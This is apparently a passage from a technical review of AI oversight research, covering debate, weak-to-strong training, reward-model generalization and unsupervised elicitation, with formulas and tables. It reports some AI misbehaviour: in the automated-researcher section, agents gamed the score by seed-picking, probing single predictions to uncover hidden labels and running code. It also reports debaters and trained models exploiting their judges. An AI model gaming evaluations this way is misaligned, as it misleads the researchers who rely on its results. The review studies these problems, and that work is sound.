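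The judge also knows from the format that exactly one answer is right, so a judge who can rule out one option can pick the other without understanding it. With two chatbot answers, both can contain errors, and the better one may just have the less harmful error. Elasky and colleagues avoid giving this clue by having the judge accept or reject a single solution.

Debates put some persuasive writing back into the task, but experimenters usually control its length. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker, so they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to write no more than 100 words per turn. These limits make it easier to see whether debate itself helps, but they also remove extra length, one of the main reasons people choose the worse of two chatbot answers.

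The judge's preference for long outputs returns when the limits on the critic are removed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which an unrestricted critic learned to win by writing at length. The paper concludes that a model trained by debate will exploit its judge unless the rules prevent it. It also warns that results on value judgements and tasks where correctness is ambiguous may differ from its results on mathematics.

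A dataset question can be ambiguous too, but it has an answer key, and Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. A chatbot user's question has no answer key. The better answer depends on why the user is asking and what they already know, so a debater might first have to find that out. Debaters could also win by persuading the user to see the question in a misleading way, which a fixed answer key makes pointless.

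Results on standard datasets may therefore not carry over to reward models, and there is some evidence that they don't. In a 2023 experiment, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' labels, which worked much better for 22 standard language tasks than for comparisons of ChatGPT answers.

### Memorised answers and faulty keys

AI developers can usually train on any dataset that is freely available. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their chatbot had to some extent been trained on the task. This is a shortcoming because oversight matters most when a model does something unlike its training.

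A different problem in the story experiments is that a model judge may remember the story the experimenters believe they have hidden from it. QuALITY's science fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a public archive of books, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 likely saw the stories in training. This isn't a problem when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters receive the story anyway.

The usual check is to give the judge only the question and answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% on this check, which gives no sign that they remembered the stories. The blind judge at Anthropic scored 67%, far above the 50% expected from guessing. It may have remembered some stories, or the wrong answers may have sounded less likely. The trained judge scored 77.7%, so debate would look more than twice as useful if it were compared with guessing instead of with the blind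 judge.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which all the untimed readers agreed with the key. From this, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would match the key about 92.5% of the time.

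The formula for imperfect labels gives an idea of the effect. If the key is right 92.5% of the time and errors are independent, a measured accuracy of 84% corresponds to a true accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.84 - 0.5}{2 \times 0.925 - 1} = 0.90.$$

The judges may not have been quite that good, because they knew question writers make mistakes and could try to predict those mistakes. Bad questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, which is only about three debates.

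MMLU had recurring formatting errors, which Bowman and colleagues found in pilot tests. The dataset's maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. Researchers had already been testing models on MMLU, but Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to ask people to answer its questions.

### Tests wear out

In the 2022 experiment, the best prompting method got Bowman and colleagues' chatbot to about 66% on MMLU, which left plenty of room for people to improve on it. Newer models soon solve tests like this. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder collection of questions from many disciplines, and the best model in their paper scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the help of tools. In less than two years, models went from getting few of the questions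 right to getting most of them right, though the tools account for some of the difference.

A test that judges already do well on leaves little room to measure whether an oversight method helps. If a judge already answers 95% of the questions correctly, even a perfect method can add only 5 percentage points, and detecting a smaller gain takes a very large number of questions.

Errors in the answer key also do more harm when a test is solved. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons with 100 wrong labels, the rater contradicted 260 labels, of which 80 were wrong. A judge who is right 98% of the time would contradict only 116 labels, of which 98 would be wrong. Someone who collected the judge's apparent mistakes to find the remaining difficult questions would mostly find errors in the key.

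Elasky and colleagues encountered both problems when choosing their data. Most of the benchmarks they surveyed were "either saturated or noisily labeled" (*saturated* means that models already score close to the maximum). One of the two they chose was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a solution must match a hidden grid exactly. Their best model solved 62.5% of the puzzles. Later in 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

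A test that the newest models have solved can still be hard for older or smaller models. The judges in the puzzle experiment solved 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles on their own, compared with just over 60% for the models they were judging. Researchers can maintain such a gap by choosing a weak enough model as the judge, which they cannot do with human judges.

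## Using a weak model in place of the human judge

Many oversight experiments use a small AI model as the judge instead of a person because it costs less and gives results within hours. In the best-known example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models did far better than the smaller ones on standard language tasks, but only slightly better on comparisons of ChatGPT answers. Researchers have since reported much higher scores on comparisons, but the improvements often shrink or disappear with a different dataset or larger models.

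### What a small model saves and what it misses

An experiment with human judges usually takes weeks to set up. Researchers have to find participants and test and revise the instructions, often several times, and a participant may need tens of minutes for one question. With a small model as the judge, they can try a new method in a few hours, repeat it as often as they like and change one detail at a time. They can also use tasks that most people find easy, as long as the small model finds them hard. This has been called *artificial sandwiching* since 2022, because in ordinary sandwiching the non-expert supervisor is a person. The debates about hidden stories that used model judges were also artificial sandwiching.

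A small model may not make the same mistakes as a person, though. It might choose the 95% answer about the medical test because it can't do the arithmetic, while a hurried rater chooses it because four confident paragraphs look like expert work. A method that fixes the arithmetic could help the model but not the rater. When Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge, debate raised people's accuracy but had mixed effects on models.

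Another problem is that the small and large models may have the same goals. If two chatbots come from the same developer and differ only in ability, the small one can do well by asking the large one for the answer and copying it. That would be a bad policy for a person who has reason to doubt that the large model is trying to help. Debate avoids the problem by assigning one side a wrong answer to defend. Another option is to give the small model a goal in instructions hidden from the large model, and see whether the large model can learn the goal from their exchanges. This is closer to what training on human feedback has to achieve, because there the model has to learn what it should do from a person who already knows what they want.

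### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues left out the exchanges altogether. In their experiment, the weak model only supplies labels, and the question is how much a strong model can learn from them. They used base versions of models in the GPT-4 family, meaning models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. For each task, the experiment has three steps:

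1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Measure its accuracy, then have it label a new set of examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for everything the large model could do on the task.

For comparisons, the "true" label is the choice that a human rater made. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the weak supervisor's accuracy to the strong ceiling:

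$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong ceiling is 75%. A student that scores 61.5% has recovered 1.5 of the 15 points between them, so its PGR is 10%. A student that scores 67.5% has a PGR of 50%, and one that scores 72% has a PGR of 80%.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its supervisor because the large model has already learned a lot about the task from its training text, so the labels only need to point it to the right knowledge. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge whether the code does what the user asked. The risk is that the student learns to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would copy every mistake and its PGR would be zero.

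How much a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If the supervisor always prefers the longer answer, the student can easily learn that pattern, whereas labels swapped at random, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, contain no pattern to learn.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out a simple case exactly. Their student is a linear model fitted by least squares, and the measure of error is the average squared error. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, $E_{\text{kept}}$, and a part that it can't, $E_{\text{lost}}$. If $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, then

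$$\text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{kept}}, \qquad \text{gain over the supervisor} = E_{\text{lost}} - A.$$

Suppose a supervisor's error of 5 is made up of parts of 4 and 1, and $A$ is 2. A student that can't represent the larger part has an error of 3, which is better than the supervisor's, while one that can't represent the smaller part has an error of 6, which is worse. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which equally accurate supervisors produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

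A small model that is right as often as a human rater may therefore still be a poor stand-in for one. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which case applies. Two situations can look identical from the supervisors' labels alone but require opposite decisions about whether to train on those labels, so the experimenter needs some true labels to tell them apart.

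### Language tasks and chatbot comparisons

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of reviews; chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move; and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
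| PGR with plain training | Often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Most successful addition | Confidence loss | Several small steps through models of intermediate size | Generative finetuning |
| Effect | Median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% in the hardest case | Clear gain, largest for big students | PGR up by about 10 to 20 points |

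The *confidence loss* is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. Suppose the supervisor labels answer A as better, but the student gives answer B a 90% chance of being better. Ordinary training pushes the student toward A, and the extra term partly cancels that push. The rise from 25% to nearly 80% occurred with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, probably because their own predictions are less reliable.

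The students did copy some mistakes. With plain training, they in many cases agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, then at least 20 of every 100 answers must be shared mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this overlap. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

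On the ChatGPT comparisons, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels.

In generative finetuning, the large model learns to predict the text of the prompts and answers in the comparison data before it is trained on the weak labels. It sees good and bad answers alike and is not told which ones the raters preferred. The aim is to make what the model knows about chatbot answers easier to draw out. Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling the same extra step, so the gain of 10 to 20 points in PGR is not just the result of a better model. Together with ideal stopping, generative finetuning raised PGR to about 30 to 40%. However, some of the answers may have come from people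 or stronger models, so the text may have taught the large model something that would not be available when supervising a model more capable than anyone.

Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and comparisons as an open question. Even if human choices are unreliable, random errors in the test labels can't explain a low PGR, because they shrink the numerator and denominator of the PGR formula by the same factor. For example, if 80% of the labels are right, the earlier formula for imperfect reference labels turns true accuracies of 60%, 61.5% and 75% into measured accuracies of 56%, 56.9% and 65%. The student then recovers 0.9 of 9 points instead of 1.5 of 15, which is 10% in both cases.

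Errors that raters share could matter more. A strong model trained on human choices can learn the raters' habits, such as favouring long answers, and those habits count as correct on the test. A student that judged quality better than the raters would lose points for it. Some of the missing 90% may therefore be knowledge of raters' habits rather than of what makes an answer good, but the experiment can't separate the two.

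The models' familiarity with the tasks may also play a part. On many of the language tasks, giving the largest models five labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them, which suggests that they already knew how to do those tasks. They had less opportunity to learn what OpenAI's raters would prefer.

### Why the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a future model. They call the first *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human text. When raters prefer the 95% answer, such a model can easily fit their labels by predicting what a hurried person would choose. The students in the experiment had no similar ability to predict the mistakes of small language models, and the larger students seemed to have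 trouble learning those mistakes. Models trained on human labels might copy far more of their raters' mistakes.

The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The large models had probably read questions much like those in the language datasets, along with human answers. A model that surpasses people would have to learn some of its abilities without examples in human text, for instance by trial and error, and those abilities may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

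A small experiment with images is somewhat reassuring about leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels, and so had never seen anyone classify a picture. The newer model became clearly more accurate than AlexNet. They also ran initial tests on imitation, using weak labels with different kinds of mistakes. With plain training, students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate, but the confidence loss could help even when they were easy to imitate. As a further check, they suggest having people with about a third-grade education supervise the strongest models.

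### From comparisons people can judge to those they can't

A developer could also avoid weak labels by having people label only the comparisons they can judge well and relying on the reward model to apply what it learned to harder ones. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tests reward models on 69 changes of subject, difficulty or style. Each test trains a reward model on one set of comparisons and measures its accuracy on a different one.

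A model with 30 billion parameters that had learned to judge answers about Python programming was right 84% of the time on questions about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right 75% of the time on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote comparisons to find out what the reward models had learned. In one, simplified here, the task is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The better answer is the one not in capitals, but reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the one in capitals, which a person tempted by the money would give. Clymer and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to favour answers that resemble what people write on the internet, which are usually good answers too, rather than to judge whether an answer follows the instructions. In most cases,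 the reward models preferred the text that a language model would rate as more probable.

This matters for hard comparisons because the two rules give the same verdict on most easy ones, so a developer could check thousands of those and see no sign of a problem. Methods that read a reward model's internal activations did better than ordinary training, but still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 most difficult tests.

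Newer reward models also have trouble with changing preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, where the right choice depends on a user's preference instead of one general standard. The best reward model picked the right answer from several only 49% of the time.

### When a student changes datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined the two problems in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained students on a weak model's labels for one preference dataset, then tested the students on others. Three datasets were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In both the Llama and Qwen families, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. The table shows the results for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

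| Trained on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The plain student looks competent on HelpSteer3 but barely beats chance on Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed within one dataset without learning anything more general.

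The weak labels explain only a small part of this failure, though. The large model trained on the original labels also drops to 61%. Across all 24 changes of dataset, plain students scored on average 6.4 points below a large model trained on the new dataset's own labels. Training the student on the old dataset's true labels still leaves a gap of 5.2 points, so the weak supervisor accounts for only 1.2. The plain student scored higher than its supervisor in 22 of the 24 changes, tied in one and trailed by 0.04 points in the other, but both can judge poorly on the new dataset.

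Part of the difficulty is that the datasets reflect different preferences. HelpSteer3 combines graded judgements from several people, Anthropic's raters chose the better reply, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements for UltraFeedback. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues can't say which of these differences is responsible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a partial answer, based on theory and a small experiment. To work on new comparisons, a reward model needs clear gaps between its scores and training data that covers the kinds of comparison it will be used on.

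To train the anchored student in the table, Le and colleagues propose adding a penalty that grows as the student's internal activations drift from those of the original, untrained model. The student can still learn from the labels, but the penalty discourages it from losing general knowledge that the labels don't draw on. Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, but it did not always work. When the Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student was right 56.8% of the time on Anthropic's data, below its supervisor's 59.4%.

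### How PGR can mislead

One student in the same experiments had a PGR of 1537.5%. The Qwen models had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The weak supervisor scored 87.97%, the large model trained on true labels 88.05%, and the student 89.20%, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375.$$

The student gained just over one point. The PGR is huge because it divides that gain by a gap of only 0.08 points, which is a single comparison in the test set of 1,222. Results varied by about half a point between runs with different random seeds. With the same student, the PGR would have been 212% if the strong ceiling had come out half a point higher, and −293% if it had come out half a point lower. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, this student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

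PGR is therefore useful only when the gap is much larger than the noise, and readers need the three accuracies as well as the ratio. For this reason, Le and colleagues also report the differences in percentage points.

A large gap also causes a problem, because PGR counts what the student could already do before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen models on labels from the smallest model in the family. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, the small model was right 52.6% of the time on average. The largest student scored 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the usual formula, training on the randomly chosen weak labels gives a PGR of 97%, but the student would have a PGR of 78% without any training.

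Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the untrained student. Random weak labels then recover 87% of the possible improvement, and their method, the *trust function*, recovers 101%. The trust function is a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. They trained it on MMLU questions with known answers, used it to pick the most trustworthy labels on the other benchmarks, and trained the student only on those. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct.

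Trust functions also did well on maths problems and chess puzzles. But they need true labels from a related task, and they worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. All of these tasks have answer keys. Training a trust function for hard comparisons would require comparisons with reliable verdicts, and those are scarce.

### AI agents raise the score on chat comparisons

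In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train on weak labels. The main task used chat comparisons from two HelpSteer datasets, with part of the test data drawn from other sources. A supervisor with half a billion parameters provided the labels for a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

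One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, treats a weak label as a report that may be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. The supervisor picks B, and it is right about 60% of the time on comparisons like this one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 73\%.$$

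The student then trains on the 73% instead of the supervisor's choice. The agents' method also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each comparison and updates these estimates as the student improves.

The same method brought no clear benefit at a larger scale. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and preference data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, because the model had to choose A or B without reasoning first.

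There is also reason to be careful with the 97%, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR each time. They were therefore choosing methods by their results on the test. Someone supervising a model on a truly hard task would have no such score. Some agents exploited the score directly, by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest, or by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label. On programming tasks, some ran the code instead of learning from the supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

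The agents' best method also worked on maths and programming tasks that they had not used in their search. Another of their methods worked on maths but failed on programming, where the student's own judgments were less accurate.

### A stronger model as the expert

All of these experiments except those with trust functions assume that true labels are available only for training the weak supervisor and scoring the result. In practice, a developer may be able to pay experts to review a small share of a model's work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how much a few such reviews can help on tasks that have no answer key. They too used models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed short stories written by a small Qwen model, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for alignment experiments.

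A second copy of the small model served as the judge and scored the work during training. This worked for a while, but then the expert's scores began to fall while the judge's kept rising, because the model in training had found ways to raise the judge's scores that did not raise the expert's. Ye and Benton paused training at intervals to collect new reviews from the expert and used them to improve the judge.

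They also report PGR, but use the model's quality before training as the baseline. A score of 100% means the expert rates the model's work as highly as it would if the expert had done all the scoring during training.

| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Grading guidelines drawn from the reviews | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
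| Training on the full reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Training the judge on the expert's full reviews, which included both scores and written reasons, worked best. For the research plans, giving the judge guidelines was no better than leaving it unchanged. For the stories, a judge trained only on the scores stopped being useful within about 200 training steps of each update, while one trained on the full reviews lasted much longer. A score of 60 out of 100 doesn't show whether a story had a weak ending or a dull narrator, so the judge has to guess, and the model in training can exploit a wrong guess.

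Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a judge would be useful. If a judge's scores rise and fall with the expert's across several answers to the same prompt, a small amount of training on the judge's scores should raise the expert's ratings of the work. This test was helpful for choosing between similar judges, but in some later rounds the expert's ratings fell even though the two sets of scores still moved together.

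These results are better evidence about cost than about supervising a model that surpasses its judges, because the expert was more capable than the model it supervised and could review any piece of work. Ye and Benton note that a model is a simplified stand-in for a human expert, that they tried only two tasks, and that they ran each method only once or twice. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories, so readers might not like a story that got full marks.

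### The case for testing on agents' work

The next experiments could use comparisons of long, difficult work by AI agents, such as two attempts to find and fix a bug in a large program. People will probably lose the ability to judge this work before they lose the ability to judge chat answers, because checking it means following hundreds of steps. Both attempts may end in a confident report, and the report may leave out the step that went wrong. Thorough tests or an expert with plenty of time could supply the reference labels, while the weak model would have to judge from the record of each agent's actions.

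Such comparisons would also reduce pretraining leakage. Agents learn much of what they do through reinforcement learning, and the internet contains few complete records of people working through tasks the way agents do. A strong student would therefore have less human judgement to draw on from pretraining, just as a future model might.

They would not make a small model err like a person. To check that, researchers could have people label some of the same comparisons, adjust the human and small-model labels to be equally accurate, and train one student on each set. According to Li and Cai's analysis, the students could still perform differently. If the student trained on human labels copied more mistakes, PGR figures from small models would overstate how well human supervision works.

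## Training on a model's own judgements instead of human ones

A strong model that trains on weak labels tends to copy some of their mistakes, so a developer might try training without such labels. In *unsupervised elicitation*, a model labels the comparisons itself and trains on its own labels instead of human ones. In 2025, the best-known method of this kind matched or slightly beat training on human labels on several small datasets. Later work found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same data, and that such methods can learn to judge a text by the wrong feature, such as its political leaning instead of its accuracy.

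### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). The method uses a base model, on the idea that it has already learned from its training text what correct and helpful answers look like.

ICM turns each comparison into two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the model has to label each claim true or false. A good set of labels should be easy to guess from one another. To measure this, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

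$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}).$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled claims, $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. This *mutual predictability* score is never above zero, and it is close to zero when the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognise from examples.

There is an easy way to get a high score without judging anything, which is to label every claim true. After many claims labelled true, the model will confidently predict "true" for the next one. ICM therefore adds a consistency rule: if A is better than B, B can't be better than A. The full score is

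$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability matters relative to consistency. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule on comparisons of chatbot answers, the search almost always ended with the same label everywhere.

Suppose there are four comparisons, and so eight claims. The short answer is correct in two comparisons, including the medical test, and the long answer is correct in the other two. The table uses invented probabilities and sets $\alpha$ to 1. For simplicity, the model predicts each label from the labels on the other three comparisons.

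| Labels say that the better answer is | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 90% | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| The longer one | 80% | −1.79 | 0 | −1.79 |
| The correct one, except on the medical test | 10% on the medical test, 70% elsewhere | −6.75 | 0 | −6.75 |
| Both (every claim is true) | 95% | −0.41 | 4 | −4.41 |

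The correct labels score highest. A single mistake on the medical test lowers the score because it doesn't fit the pattern in the other comparisons, so choosing labels by score can correct an isolated error. But labels that always favour the longer answer are also consistent, and they score lower only because the model predicts them less confidently. If it predicted them with 95% confidence instead of 80%, they would score highest, at −0.41, and there would be no contradiction among them to reveal the problem.

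Real datasets have far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
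5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from settling too early on a mediocre set of labels. With the published settings, the search accepts a drop of 2 points about 82% of the time at the start and about 21% after 1,000 steps.

Step 4 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is often too weak. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$. In the example, this value would again give the highest score to the labelling that marks every claim true (−24.5, against −42.1 for the correct labels). They found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions.

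### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three public datasets and on a task that people find difficult. In GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school maths problems are correct, and in TruthfulQA, it judges whether answers to questions about common misconceptions are true. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers. In the fourth task, it reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one by the man. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

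| Task | ICM's labels | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts. The reference labels come from what the bloggers reported about themselves rather than from human judgements, so a model can score higher than people by being right more often. The task is narrow, though, and nobody wrote the posts to mislead a judge.

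Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict how well a model will learn from labels, including those from weak supervisors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels worked better because they are closer to the model's existing notion of a correct answer.

To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's training text connects good poetry with the sun. In their terms, the preference was not *salient* to the model, meaning that the model would not readily pick it out.

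The values of a known social group may be easier, since the model's training data probably describes them. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to produce examples of particular groups' values without human supervision, then used those examples to steer a model toward the values.

### What the Alpaca result measures

Alpaca is the only one of the four tasks on which ICM did better than training on the dataset's own labels. Those training labels each came from one person, while the reference label for each test comparison was the majority choice of four people. One person's label reflects their own tastes and mistakes, some of which cancel out in a group. ICM's lead of 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons, suggests that the model was better at recovering a human consensus from its own judgements than from individual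 people's labels. Wen and colleagues did not train a model on majority labels, which would have made a fairer comparison.

The result can't show that the model judges better than the group, because the test counts any disagreement with the majority as a mistake. As in the earlier example of 100 comparisons, a reward model that shared the raters' errors would outscore one that was always right.

The researchers also used ICM to train a chatbot. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 comparisons with ICM. The researchers trained a first reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, and then trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels.

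An assistant trained with this reward model won 60% of its comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled version. Another reward model, from the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the answers, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the assistant's answers or that they were more often correct. If both reward models favoured long or confident answers, an assistant that learned to write them would win. Both assistants did far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

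A later version of the paper used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus as the judge. In this version, the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety than the one trained with them, but worse on maths and code.

Tests of the reward models show a similar limit. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, human labels gave better results on average than ICM. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, tricky chat answers and maths. Most of the reward models were close to chance there, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. A reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat one trained on 512 human labels by about 6 points.

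### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. Showing a base model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap in performance between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of the best result from correct examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are better, so the examples probably help by showing the model what kind of task it is doing.

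The most successful simple method has the model label some claims, then gives the two claims about each comparison opposite labels by keeping the more confident prediction. Those labels become the examples for the next round. Suppose the model gives the claim that the 2% answer is better a 60% chance of being true, and the opposite claim 70%. The method labels the second claim true and the first false, so the labels are consistent but favour the wrong answer.

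This method closed 83 to 100% of the gap when the labels served as examples in a prompt, and 91 to 99% when the model trained on them. The method does not directly optimise mutual predictability, but using earlier labels as examples may still increase it. A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), treats ICM, debate and this kind of repeated labelling as related ways of finding sets of answers to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability. If this is right, the simple version's strong results are less surprising.

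The simple method also needs much less compute. Each step of ICM needs a fresh prediction for every label so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of claims. Shrivastava and colleagues took hours to label 256 claims with ICM on four high-end chips, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than chance, before the search had labelled all 256 claims. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs. As with weak labels, knowing when to stop would require reference labels to show when accuracy had peaked.

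Some of the original scores may have been too high or too low for other reasons. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label. If the model correctly labelled one answer as false, the rule could reveal that others were false too. In the author task, the prompt ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the untrained model's accuracy. That model was right about 75% of the time in the new tests, compared with 65% originally, so it was already much more accurate than people and had little left to gain from training.

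With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, the simple methods no longer matched training on correct labels, which improved accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50 and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training set mainly brings out what a model has already learned, while a large one teaches it something new, which the model's own labels can't do.

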